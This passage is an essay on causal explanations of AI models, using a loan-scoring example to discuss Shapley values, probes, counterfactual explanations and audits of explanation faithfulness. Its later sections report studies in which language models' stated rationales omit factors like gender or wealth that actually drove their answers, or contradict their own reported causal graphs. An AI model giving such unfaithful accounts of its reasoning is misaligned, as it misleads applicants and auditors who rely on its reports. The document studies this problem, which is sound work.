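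This answers Buijsman for individual decisions, but he is right that some facts about models have mathematical explanations. One of his examples is a conflict between three standards of fairness. Suppose a lender wants its model to flag the same share of two groups as likely defaulters, to catch the same share t of actual defaulters in each, and to clear the same share n of those who repay. If a share b of a group defaults, the model flags

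b × t + (1 − b) × (1 − n) = (1 − n) + b × (t + n − 1)

If the model flags 80% of defaulters (t = 0.8) and does not flag 90% of repayers (n = 0.9), it flags 17% of a group in which 10% default and 24% of a group in which 20% default. Whatever changes the lender makes to its computers, the two shares can be equal only if t + n = 1, which means the model flags defaulters and repayers at the same rate and so is useless.

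### Looking inside the model

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, which we could in principle write as one giant function, would not explain what the model does in a particular context. They call it the "re-description fallacy" to treat phrases such as "it multiplies matrices" or "it predicts the next word" as if they settled how a model works. They want to know which internal parts make a difference, and they use Woodward's definition of a direct cause to define this.

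Othello-GPT is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying complex networks the way biologists study organisms, because training creates working parts that no programmer designed. They describe how Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The group has about 50,000 parameters and spans five layers. The researchers tested it with artificial images to rule out that it recognised only certain curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, copying the structure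 they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Buijsman could redescribe these experiments as calculations of what the function would output if its intermediate values were different, so they do not refute him. But they show that there is more to explain than how outputs depend on inputs. Two networks could compute the same function with different internal parts, and a claim about those parts could be true of only one network.

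Kästner and Crook give an example of why a model's parts matter. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. The label caused the mistake, but knowing this does not explain why the label affected the classification more than the apple did. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

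### What counterfactual explanations leave out

Lenders can give applicants some causal information without looking inside the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision, and software can search for the smallest such change. This is causal information by Woodward's standard, because making the change would alter the decision. But the explanation may leave out other causes.

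Suppose another lender's model adds 0.10 to the score of every foreign applicant:

S = 0.50 − 0.005 × I + 0.50 × D + 0.10 × N

Here N is 1 for a foreign applicant and 0 otherwise, and the lender again refuses scores above 0.30. A foreign applicant who earns $50,000 and has no past default scores 0.35. Raising the income to $60,000 would lower the score to 0.30, and changing N to 0 would lower it to 0.25. Either change would lead to approval, so both income and nationality caused the refusal.

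However, the software can find the smallest change only if the lender has chosen how to compare a change in income with a change in nationality. If the lender counts a change in nationality as very large, or excludes it because applicants can't easily make it, the explanation will mention only income. It will then be true but leave out a possible reason for the applicant to contest the decision.

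Changing one field at a time can miss causes, because reversing a refusal sometimes takes two changes together, as it did for the earlier applicant with both a low income and a past default. An auditor who wants a complete list of causes therefore has to test combinations too. A form with twenty fields has 1,048,575 combinations of one or more fields, without counting the different values to try in each field.

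Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition excludes changes that contribute nothing, such as moving the application from Monday to Thursday when raising the income is enough. Applicants may need one list of all the causes, to help them decide whether to contest the refusal, and another of the changes they could realistically make before applying again.

### Reasons and causes

A language model usually explains a refusal in words, such as "the applicant's income is too low to support the repayments". If an auditor then finds that changing the income doesn't change the decision, someone might defend the model by saying that the sentence was a justification, not a causal claim.

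According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s thought that reasons could not cause anything. On their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, recalls that one of the main arguments for this view was that causal claims depend on laws, which we learn by induction, but we can usually know someone's reasons for acting without knowing any such law.

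Davidson challenged this view in a 1963 essay, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The commentary *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* quotes his point that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Suppose a loan officer believes that an applicant earns too little, and refuses the loan. But he often approves people with the same income, and he refuses this applicant because he dislikes her accent. Her low income would justify the refusal equally well whether or not it was why he refused. Acting *because of* a reason must therefore differ from merely having one in something other than justification, and Davidson thinks the difference is causation.

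The same distinction applies to a language model, even if it has no beliefs or intentions. Suppose a model refuses an application and gives the applicant's low income, the only problem on the form, as its reason. If raising the income does not change the decision but replacing the applicant's foreign name does, the model did not refuse because of the low income, even though low income may be a good reason to refuse.

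Davidson agrees that explaining an action by reasons does not require laws, but he holds that the explanation can still be causal. The same event can have several descriptions, and a law may cover it under one description but not another. "The model read a low income" and a description of voltages on a chip could refer to the same event, so a causal claim about the model does not need a law that connects incomes with refusals. This also counts against Buijsman's argument, because a description in terms of numbers can refer to a physical event too.

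In a later essay, Davidson adds that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the person considers best, as when people act against their own judgement. So if debt is "the most important factor" in a model's rationale, this could mean that debt is the best reason to refuse or that it has the largest effect on the score. An experiment can test only the claim about the effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant but still disputed. Some philosophers think we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to the agent. *Reasons for Action* (2011) finds that Davidson's answer has caused some confusion, and offers a different account of the agent's own reasons. A lender can leave this debate unsettled by reading a rationale purely as a justification and judging whether the grounds are good. But it then can't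 use the rationale to predict how the model will treat the next applicant, or as evidence that nationality played no part.

### When people misreport their reasons

People can also sincerely misreport what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often cannot accurately report the causes of their judgements and choices.

PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers asked passers-by in a shopping mall to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

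Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer questions about what influenced their behaviour by using general theories of what causes what. People report a factor as an influence if it seems a plausible cause, and deny its influence if it does not. Their reports are accurate when the real influences happen to be noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson argue that even then, the accuracy does not come from direct awareness of the process.

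Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes they said people can't report, and that some related studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of these, Nisbett and Bellows's study, found clear evidence that people did have access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers who think the stocking experiment discredits introspection about decisions misunderstand what introspection is about. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its softness may be right about what she was thinking, even if the pair's position made it seem softer.

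The experiment also shows less about each shopper than about the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 shoppers choose the pair on the right, 10 choose the pair on the left, and 25 choose each of the other two. If 25 would have chosen the right-hand pair regardless of position, then position changed the choice of only 15 of those 40. Any one of the 40 could be right to deny that position influenced her, but if all 40 deny it, some of them are wrong.

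These experiments were on people, so they are not evidence about language models, but they suggest how a model's explanation could mislead. A model's training text includes enough about lending for it to give a plausible rationale for refusing a loan without any information about its own processing. If the rationale cites income, and income does affect the decision, the model may be right only because of this general knowledge. A better test is whether the model reports an implausible influence. For example, if its score depends on the order in which the form lists the applicant's debts, general knowledge about lending would not lead it to say so.

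### What a causal claim has to specify

Neither objection rules out claims about what would happen if someone changed the input or an internal state of the running system. But "income influenced the refusal" is too vague to test. Take the first lender's equation, without the nationality term, and an applicant who earns $20,000, has no past default and scores 0.40:

| Change to the form | New score | Does the score change? | Does the decision change? |
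|---|---|---|---|
| Income from $20,000 to $30,000 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| Income from $20,000 to $60,000 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Weekday from Monday to Thursday | 0.40 | No | No |

To be testable, a causal claim must specify its variables. In a claim about a loan application, for example, "income" could mean the figure on the form or what the applicant actually earns, and its effect could be on the score, the decision or later repayment.

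A causal explanation also states which changes it allows and what stays fixed. An auditor who edits only the income figure learns the effect of that figure, but an applicant who finds a better-paid job may also change address and pay off debts, which would change other fields on the form. The range of incomes matters too, because the equation in this example applies only up to $100,000.

Finally, the claim needs a contrast for both the cause and the effect. An income of $20,000 instead of $60,000 explains why the lender refused instead of approving. An income of $20,000 instead of $30,000 doesn't explain the refusal, but it does explain why the score was 0.40 instead of 0.35.

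A complete claim would be "With this version of the model and the rest of the form unchanged, an income of $60,000 instead of $20,000 would have led to an approval instead of a refusal." An auditor can test this by running the model, whether the claim came from a researcher or from the model itself. If the model's explanation is only that income mattered, the auditor first has to find out which incomes are being compared, because the claim may be true for some pairs of incomes and false for others.

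## What observational evidence can show

An auditor can test a causal claim about the loan model by running the model on changed forms. Often, though, the only evidence is a log of what the model has already done. A lender can record every application, its score, and the activations, which are the numbers the model's internal parts compute. Several popular explanation methods start from such logs, and people often read the results as causal claims.

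### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides the credit for a single output among the inputs. The best-known method borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. The players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in winnings when they join. That increase depends on who has joined already, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. For a model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. With M inputs, the credit for input i is

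φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over all M! orders, T is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v(T) is the score we expect when we know only the inputs in T. There are two ways to work out that expectation. The observational version averages the score over applicants who share the known values:

v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

The interventional version sets the known inputs and draws the others from all applicants, whatever the known values are:

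v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)]

Suppose a lender's form asks for an applicant's debt, x₁, and number of credit cards, x₂. Both are in standard deviations above the average, and their correlation is 0.8. The lender's risk rating is simply f = x₁, so it ignores the cards. One applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1. If the two inputs follow a joint normal distribution, the average debt among applicants with x₂ = 1 is 0.8. The expected ratings are then:

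| Known inputs | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt only | 1 | 1 |
| Cards only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The observational and interventional versions differ only when we know the number of cards but not the debt. Someone with many cards probably has a lot of debt, so the observational version gives a high expected rating. The interventional version sets the number of cards and leaves debt at its average.

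With two inputs there are two orders, debt first or cards first. The observational values are

φ₁ = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6

φ₂ = ½ × [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4

and the interventional values are

φ₁ = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1

φ₂ = ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

The observational version therefore gives 40% of the credit to an input that the rating never uses.

### True to the model or true to the data

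Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularised Shapley values for machine learning in 2017, defined them with the observational expectation but approximated that expectation with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and warned other researchers against "improving" the software by computing the observational version more exactly. They distinguished an applicant's real debt from the figure entered into the algorithm. Real debts and credit cards may affect each other, but the entered figures cause the algorithm's output, and an analyst can change one figure without changing the other. The interventional version describes that change and requires no theory of how debts and cards are related.

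Kjersti Aas and colleagues took the opposite side. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they objected that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in real data, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs. In the example, it pairs this applicant's number of cards with everyone else's debts, including debts that people with that many cards hardly ever have.

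Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on what the values are for. An applicant who wants a better score needs the interventional values, which are true to the model. To test this, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of value. They then set the top-ranked inputs to their averages, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

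That result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, the interventional value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when someone sets that input to the average. The experiment measures only the model's prediction, so it doesn't show that applicants who made these changes would default less often.

A scientist who wants to learn about the world may prefer observational values, which are true to the data. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes that the model had ignored. They are therefore useful for choosing which genes to study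 next, although they can't show which gene in a correlated group has the effect.

The observational version can give credit to a variable that is not an input to the model. In a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, body mass index got a share of the credit because it correlates with those inputs. A lender could use this to look for proxies. If sex gets a large share of the credit for a model's scores but is not an input, other fields on the form may be proxies for it.

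Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the dispute "not a settled matter" and holds that the two versions measure different quantities. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, compute the interventional version by default. There is little left to dispute once someone has said which quantity a value measures. The danger is that an applicant who reads "40% of your rating is due to your credit cards" will close the accounts, which would not improve the rating.

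### When "true to the data" is false about causes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how observational values can mislead people about the world. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula,

Glucose = 85 + 0.4 × Carbohydrates + 40 × Diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates are in grams and diabetes is 1 or 0. Eating breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But a reading of 125 is what the formula predicts, on average, for a healthy patient who ate 100 grams, and also for a diabetic patient who ate nothing. A big breakfast explains the high reading, so it makes diabetes less likely given that reading. Carbohydrates therefore get negative observational Shapley values, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

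A good diagnostic model should lower its score after a big breakfast, so the values explain the score reasonably well and are wrong only as an account of what causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe correct the values by intervening on the other inputs instead of conditioning on them, which brings the value for carbohydrates to zero. This requires a causal graph of glucose, breakfast and diabetes, which someone has to supply from outside the data.

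*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also uses the do-operator, but applies it to the world rather than to the model's input. In the credit-card example, this means calculating the rating we would expect if the applicant really had more cards. If having more cards leads people to borrow more, average debt rises to 0.8 and the values are 0.6 and 0.4. If debt leads people to open more accounts, or if something else causes both, extra cards leave debt unchanged and the values are 1 and 0. The rating formula and the lender's records are the same in all these cases, so the choice between the two sets of values depends on the causal graph.

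The causal version suits questions about indirect effects. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, where the season affects the temperature. The interventional version attributes none of the prediction to the season. It also gives the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees, even if one is a mild winter day and the other a cool autumn day.

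### When a complete log is enough

Hidden common causes are a smaller problem in explaining the loan model's score than in explaining whether applicants default, because the score depends only on what the model reads and on its random draws. If the log contains everything the model read, the average score among logged forms with a given content equals the average score we would get by submitting such forms. A large enough log of the debt rating would include applicants with equal debts but different numbers of cards, and their ratings would be equal.

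A log can't show how a function handles input combinations that never occur. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the two inputs always have the same value, so f = x₁ and f = x₂ would produce identical logs. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proves a related general result. Suppose the inputs fully determine the output, and one input adds no information about the output once all the others are known. Then, under some technical conditions, the function ignores that input, provided the other inputs don't already fix its value.

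Application forms often violate that last condition, for example by including both annual and monthly income. The problem is worse for language models because their input is free text, and two real letters from applicants almost never differ in just one detail.

### Probes and feature labels

Researchers also look for information in a model's activations. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations, such as whether an applicant has defaulted before. A sparse autoencoder learns many features without researchers choosing a property first, and represents the activations as a combination of the few features active at once. Researchers can then use another language model to label a feature based on the texts on which it is active, for example as "mentions of unpaid bills". They score the label by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new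 text.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), classes all of this as observational evidence. Its main example is refusal, in the sense of a chatbot declining a harmful request. It sets out what evidence at each of Pearl's levels supports:

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
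| Observation | Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | A change here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's defences, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other prompts |

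The inference from the first row to the second fails for the same reason as in the prepaid phone example. An earlier layer may represent something else, such as violent language, that affects both the activations the probe reads and the refusal. The probe would then be accurate even if the layer it reads had no influence on refusal.

Joshi and colleagues also list common claims that exceed the evidence. These are the ones that most concern observation:

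| Finding | Common claim | What the finding shows |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a concept from the activations | The model computes with the concept | The information is there, whether or not the model uses it |
| A feature is active when a behaviour occurs | The feature is a cause of the behaviour | They occur together, perhaps because of a common cause |
| A probe finds a direction that predicts a concept | The model encodes the concept along that one direction | This direction predicts best on these data, and other data may give another |
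| A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations accurately | It has found the model's true features | It has found one of several sets of features that may fit equally well |
| A label predicts when a feature is active | The feature represents what the label describes | The label predicts activity, but the feature's causal role is unknown |

A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could imply a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The figure falls to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" count as ordinary naming. Only 36 of the claims rested on observational methods, and 23 of those used words such as "encodes" or "represents", which the study places at the counterfactual level.

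These figures are rough because language models did the classifying, with only moderate agreement between them, and the study ignored hedges, treating "may encode" as "encodes". Many researchers also use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. Joshi and colleagues say that the figures are no reason to distrust the findings themselves. But a loan officer who reads that the model "encodes sex" will probably conclude that sex affects the scores, which a probe can't show.

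### Why several graphs fit the same log

We can see the problem exactly with three variables. Let D be 1 if the form mentions a past default, H be 1 if a certain internal feature is active, and S be 1 if the model gives a high score. In a log of 1,000 applications, all three are 1 on 200 forms and all three are 0 on the other 800. A probe on H would predict the score perfectly. The table lists four ways in which the model could produce this log, with the score that each implies for two interventions on H:

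| Graph | Equation for the score | No past default, H switched on | Past default, H switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → H → S | S = H | High | Low |
| H ← D → S | S = D | Low | High |
| D → H → S and D → S | S = max(D, H) | High | High |
| D → H → S and D → S | S = min(D, H) | Low | Low |

In the first row, the feature passes the information on to the score. In the second, the feature responds to the past default but affects nothing. The last two rows have the same graph but different results for both interventions, so even the correct graph would not be enough to determine what H does.

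Tests of independence can often narrow down the possible graphs, but here they can't distinguish the chain D → H → S from the fork H ← D → S. In the chain, knowing D doesn't help predict S once we know H, and in the fork, knowing H doesn't help once we know D. Both are true of this log because D and H never differ. The data therefore contain more independences than either graph entails, so the Faithfulness Condition fails. This difficulty is realistic because a language model's input completely determines its activations, apart from any random draws.

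Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that more data of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. They give a minimum worst-case error on interventions for any method that learns only from observations. This minimum depends on which combinations have appeared, not on how often. In the example, even with a million forms, no method could guarantee better results than guessing the last two columns by coin flip.

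Their remedy is to keep every candidate that fits the log, find an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, run it, and discard those that predicted the wrong result. The procedure stops when no permitted intervention within a cost limit can distinguish between the remaining candidates. If the true system was among the original candidates, all the remaining candidates match it on every such intervention, including those nobody has run. For the table above, two interventions are enough to identify the correct row.

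Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 images of coloured digits in which colour and shape gave matching information, so a network could rely on either. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited, the networks' answers disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels would have. The procedure then needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network was responding to.

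The certificate depends on having the right candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, certificates covering interventions on that unit could be invalid without warning. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. An auditor who considers only the first two rows of the table has the same problem if the model follows the third.

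### Explanations of random networks

Observational methods can also find structure in a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

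The equivalent test for AI is to run an analysis on a network with random weights. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations from such networks with feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and some methods that use interventions. In one of its own experiments, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

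This happened partly because the review itself contains words such as "awful", and some of that information survives even random processing. Likewise, an auditor who reads past defaults from the loan model's activations may have found only that the form mentions them. Comparing the probe with guessing doesn't show whether the model worked out the information or it was already in the text.

Comparing a trained network with random ones can partly show whether a finding depends on training. If k of B random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1), so the lowest possible p-value with 20 random networks is 1/21, or about 0.048. Some findings pass this test. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on random networks. In another small model, probes could estimate the location of a place from its name. Much of that information was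 already in the model's representation of the individual words, but the final layers contained more of it than random layers did.

Passing the test doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the three-variable example, a random network would not reproduce the log, so the feature H would pass easily, but all four rows would remain possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers in this position report every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

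### Concept graphs from chains of rewritten texts

One way to make a log more informative is to add texts with unusual combinations of features. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, which tries to recover a graph of a language model's inference, does this in four steps:

1. The model classifies a set of texts, for example by diagnosing patients as having migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
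2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and records which diagnoses each concept supports in each text.
3. It rewrites each text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time. "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" might lose its second half. The method keeps a rewritten text if the target concept has changed as intended and no more than one or two others have changed.
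4. An algorithm for causal discovery infers a graph from the recorded concepts and diagnoses.

The rewriting is a kind of intervention, but the algorithm infers the graphs' arrows from patterns in the resulting texts. The paper evaluates the graphs by how well they predict and how stable they are.

In every setting, a node's parents predicted its value better than other sets of concepts did on average, though often by a small margin. For Google's Gemini-2-Flash, the parents of the diagnosis predicted it with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for other sets and 33% for guessing. This supports the claim that these concepts carry information about the diagnosis. It provides little evidence about the direction of the arrows, and two of the graph's main causal assumptions were built in: the diagnosis can't affect any concept, and the text can affect the diagnosis only through the concepts.

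The paper tests stability by adding more texts and finds that the arrows stop changing, so the result no longer depends on how many texts there are. But a wrong graph can be just as stable. In the three-variable example, an algorithm that always returned the chain would give the same graph for any number of forms, even if the feature had no effect.

The rule for keeping texts could also hide some of the effects the graph is supposed to show. If one concept influences three others, a rewrite that changes it should change them too, but the method would then reject the text. The same model proposes the concepts, rewrites the texts and judges the results, so its mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. The paper acknowledges this second problem, and also that it tests only the immediate parents of each node, not longer chains.

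The graphs are therefore best read as summaries of which concepts are associated in the model's own annotations. To test an arrow from light sensitivity to migraine, a researcher could check whether the diagnosis changes between each text and its rewritten version. The method already produces the texts for that comparison.

### Forecasts and hypotheses

Observational evidence can support predictions without identifying causes. A lender can forecast how many applications its model will refuse next month from the log alone, as long as the model and the kind of applicant stay the same. A probe that predicts harmful outputs can help to raise an alarm even if it detects a by-product of the real cause. Such predictions become unreliable when conditions change. For example, suppose a model's scores correlate with prepaid phone numbers but depend on other fields. A lender that predicts scores from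 those numbers will do badly after it gives every customer a prepaid phone.

Records can support causal conclusions when the input being studied was assigned at random. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned input is statistically unrelated to the outcome if and only if changing the input has no effect on the outcome's probabilities. For example, if a lender chose each applicant's application day by lottery, its ordinary records would show whether the day affects default.

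Observation is also a good source of hypotheses. An auditor with twenty fields to check can start with those that are associated with unexpectedly high scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its demands, because the aim is to find ideas worth testing. But the auditor shouldn't drop a field just because it shows no correlation with the scores, since two opposite effects may have cancelled out.

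An auditor can sometimes use a log to refute a stated causal graph as well. Suppose the loan model's graph allows only income and debt to affect the score. Scores for forms with the same income and debt should then differ only by the model's random variation. If people with prepaid phones consistently get higher scores in such a group, the graph is wrong. The phone number may not be the reason, because those applicants may also have different addresses or employers. The auditor would have to edit these fields one at a time to find out which matters.

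## Experiments that change the model's input

In an input edit, an auditor changes one stated variable in the model's input and tries to keep the rest the same. Suppose the auditor replaces the prepaid phone number on an application with a number from a phone contract, and submits both versions. If the scores differ by more than random variation, the applicant's address or employer can't be the reason, because they are the same on both forms. The auditor has measured P(S | do(Phone)), where S is the score and Phone is the number on the form, without having to know why some people have prepaid phones.

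### The graph-contract audit

*Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* uses this kind of test to check whether a model follows the causal graph it reports. The model first reports a graph for a kind of decision, such as predicting loan defaults or judging applications for admission. It then makes predictions about individual cases in fresh prompts that don't contain the graph. The audit checks whether the predictions stay stable when the prompt changes details that the graph implies are irrelevant. It also checks whether the model avoids using information from after the outcome.

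For the first check of the loan model, an auditor could move an application from Monday to Thursday. For the second, the auditor could add the collections letter to an old file, ask for a forecast as of the application date and see whether the score rises. The prompt has to state that date, because a model asked only to estimate whether this borrower defaulted would be right to use the letter.

The reported graphs often had implications specific enough to test, and the models' predictions frequently violated them. None of the several less troubling explanations considered in the audit fully accounts for the results.

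Whether the models are bad at forecasting is a separate question from whether they satisfy the contract, because accuracy compares scores with outcomes, while the contract compares the scores of two versions of the same form. The predictor that relied only on collections letters was accurate on old files because it used forbidden evidence. A model that gave every applicant a score of 0.10 would satisfy any contract but be useless to the lender.

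If a model drew a different graph each time, a violation might mean only that the auditor had tested an unrepresentative graph. A stable graph rules this out, but it doesn't show that the graph describes the model's scoring, because a model could draw the same sensible graph every time from general knowledge about lending.

Randomness in the model's output can also change the score, so a change after an edit counts as a violation only if it is larger than the change from resubmitting an identical form.

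Finally, the model may break its commitments because the later prompts don't contain them. Adding the graph as a reminder tests this, and the missing commitments did not fully explain the violations either. A reminder also changes the question slightly, from whether the graph describes the model's usual behaviour to whether the model can follow a written rule. Failures to follow the written rule should worry a lender more, because adding the graph to every prompt can't fix them.

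*Before Normative and Moral Alignment* adds that a model's size doesn't establish faithfulness either. Noise or forgotten commitments could still explain some of the violations. How serious the rest are depends partly on whether each model was describing the causes of default or of its own score.

### Factors that matter and factors that get mentioned

Most explanations are ordinary text, with no graph showing which factors are irrelevant. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as implying that any factor it leaves out is irrelevant. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials and cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, but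 none of its explanations mentioned gender.

To turn this into a general test, Matton and colleagues compare two quantities for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect on the model's answer A. For an edit that changes the concept from c to c′, it is

D = Σ P(a | c′) × ln [P(a | c′) / P(a | c)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model refused a loan in 50% of runs before an edit and 90% after it, D would be 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The causal effect is the average of D over the alternative values of the concept.

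The second quantity is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across the question's concepts, so it is high if the model's explanations mostly mention the concepts with the largest effects.

GPT-4o listed the concepts and wrote the edited questions. Three models then answered each version 50 times. The researchers used 30 questions from a benchmark for social bias, called BBQ, and 30 from a set of medical licensing questions, called MedQA. With so few questions, they used a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts. The average scores, with 90% credible intervals, were:

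| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. One checks the oven temperature and the other asks for help with measurements, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 and their tasks had an effect of 0.03, but its explanations always mentioned the tasks and never the wealth.

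GPT-3.5 also mentioned wealth in only 2% of its explanations, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 on its answers. Its correlation score on this question was still 0.72, because it always mentioned the tasks, which had an even larger effect. The score can therefore be high even when the explanations wrongly present a factor as irrelevant. A lender worried about one forbidden factor should check the result for that factor rather than the overall score.

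Explanations can also cite factors that hardly mattered. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) looks for the same problem in legal reasoning by altering the authority a model cites. It points out that the authority can be real and accurately described even if the model's verdict doesn't depend on it.

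### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. An earlier kind of test planted a misleading cue in the prompt, but newer models largely ignore such cues. The observer, which is another language model, sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the second question, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The measure is called the normalised simulatability gain:

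Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 percentage points it could have risen.

The experiment covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and used five models as observers. It drew 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

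Any plausible explanation might help an observer, even if it reveals nothing about the particular model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% in the GPT-5 family, and by less in the other families. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, so most of it could come from general knowledge of the task.

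For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. By that principle it should also have gone straight when the researchers swapped the genders, but it chose to swerve.

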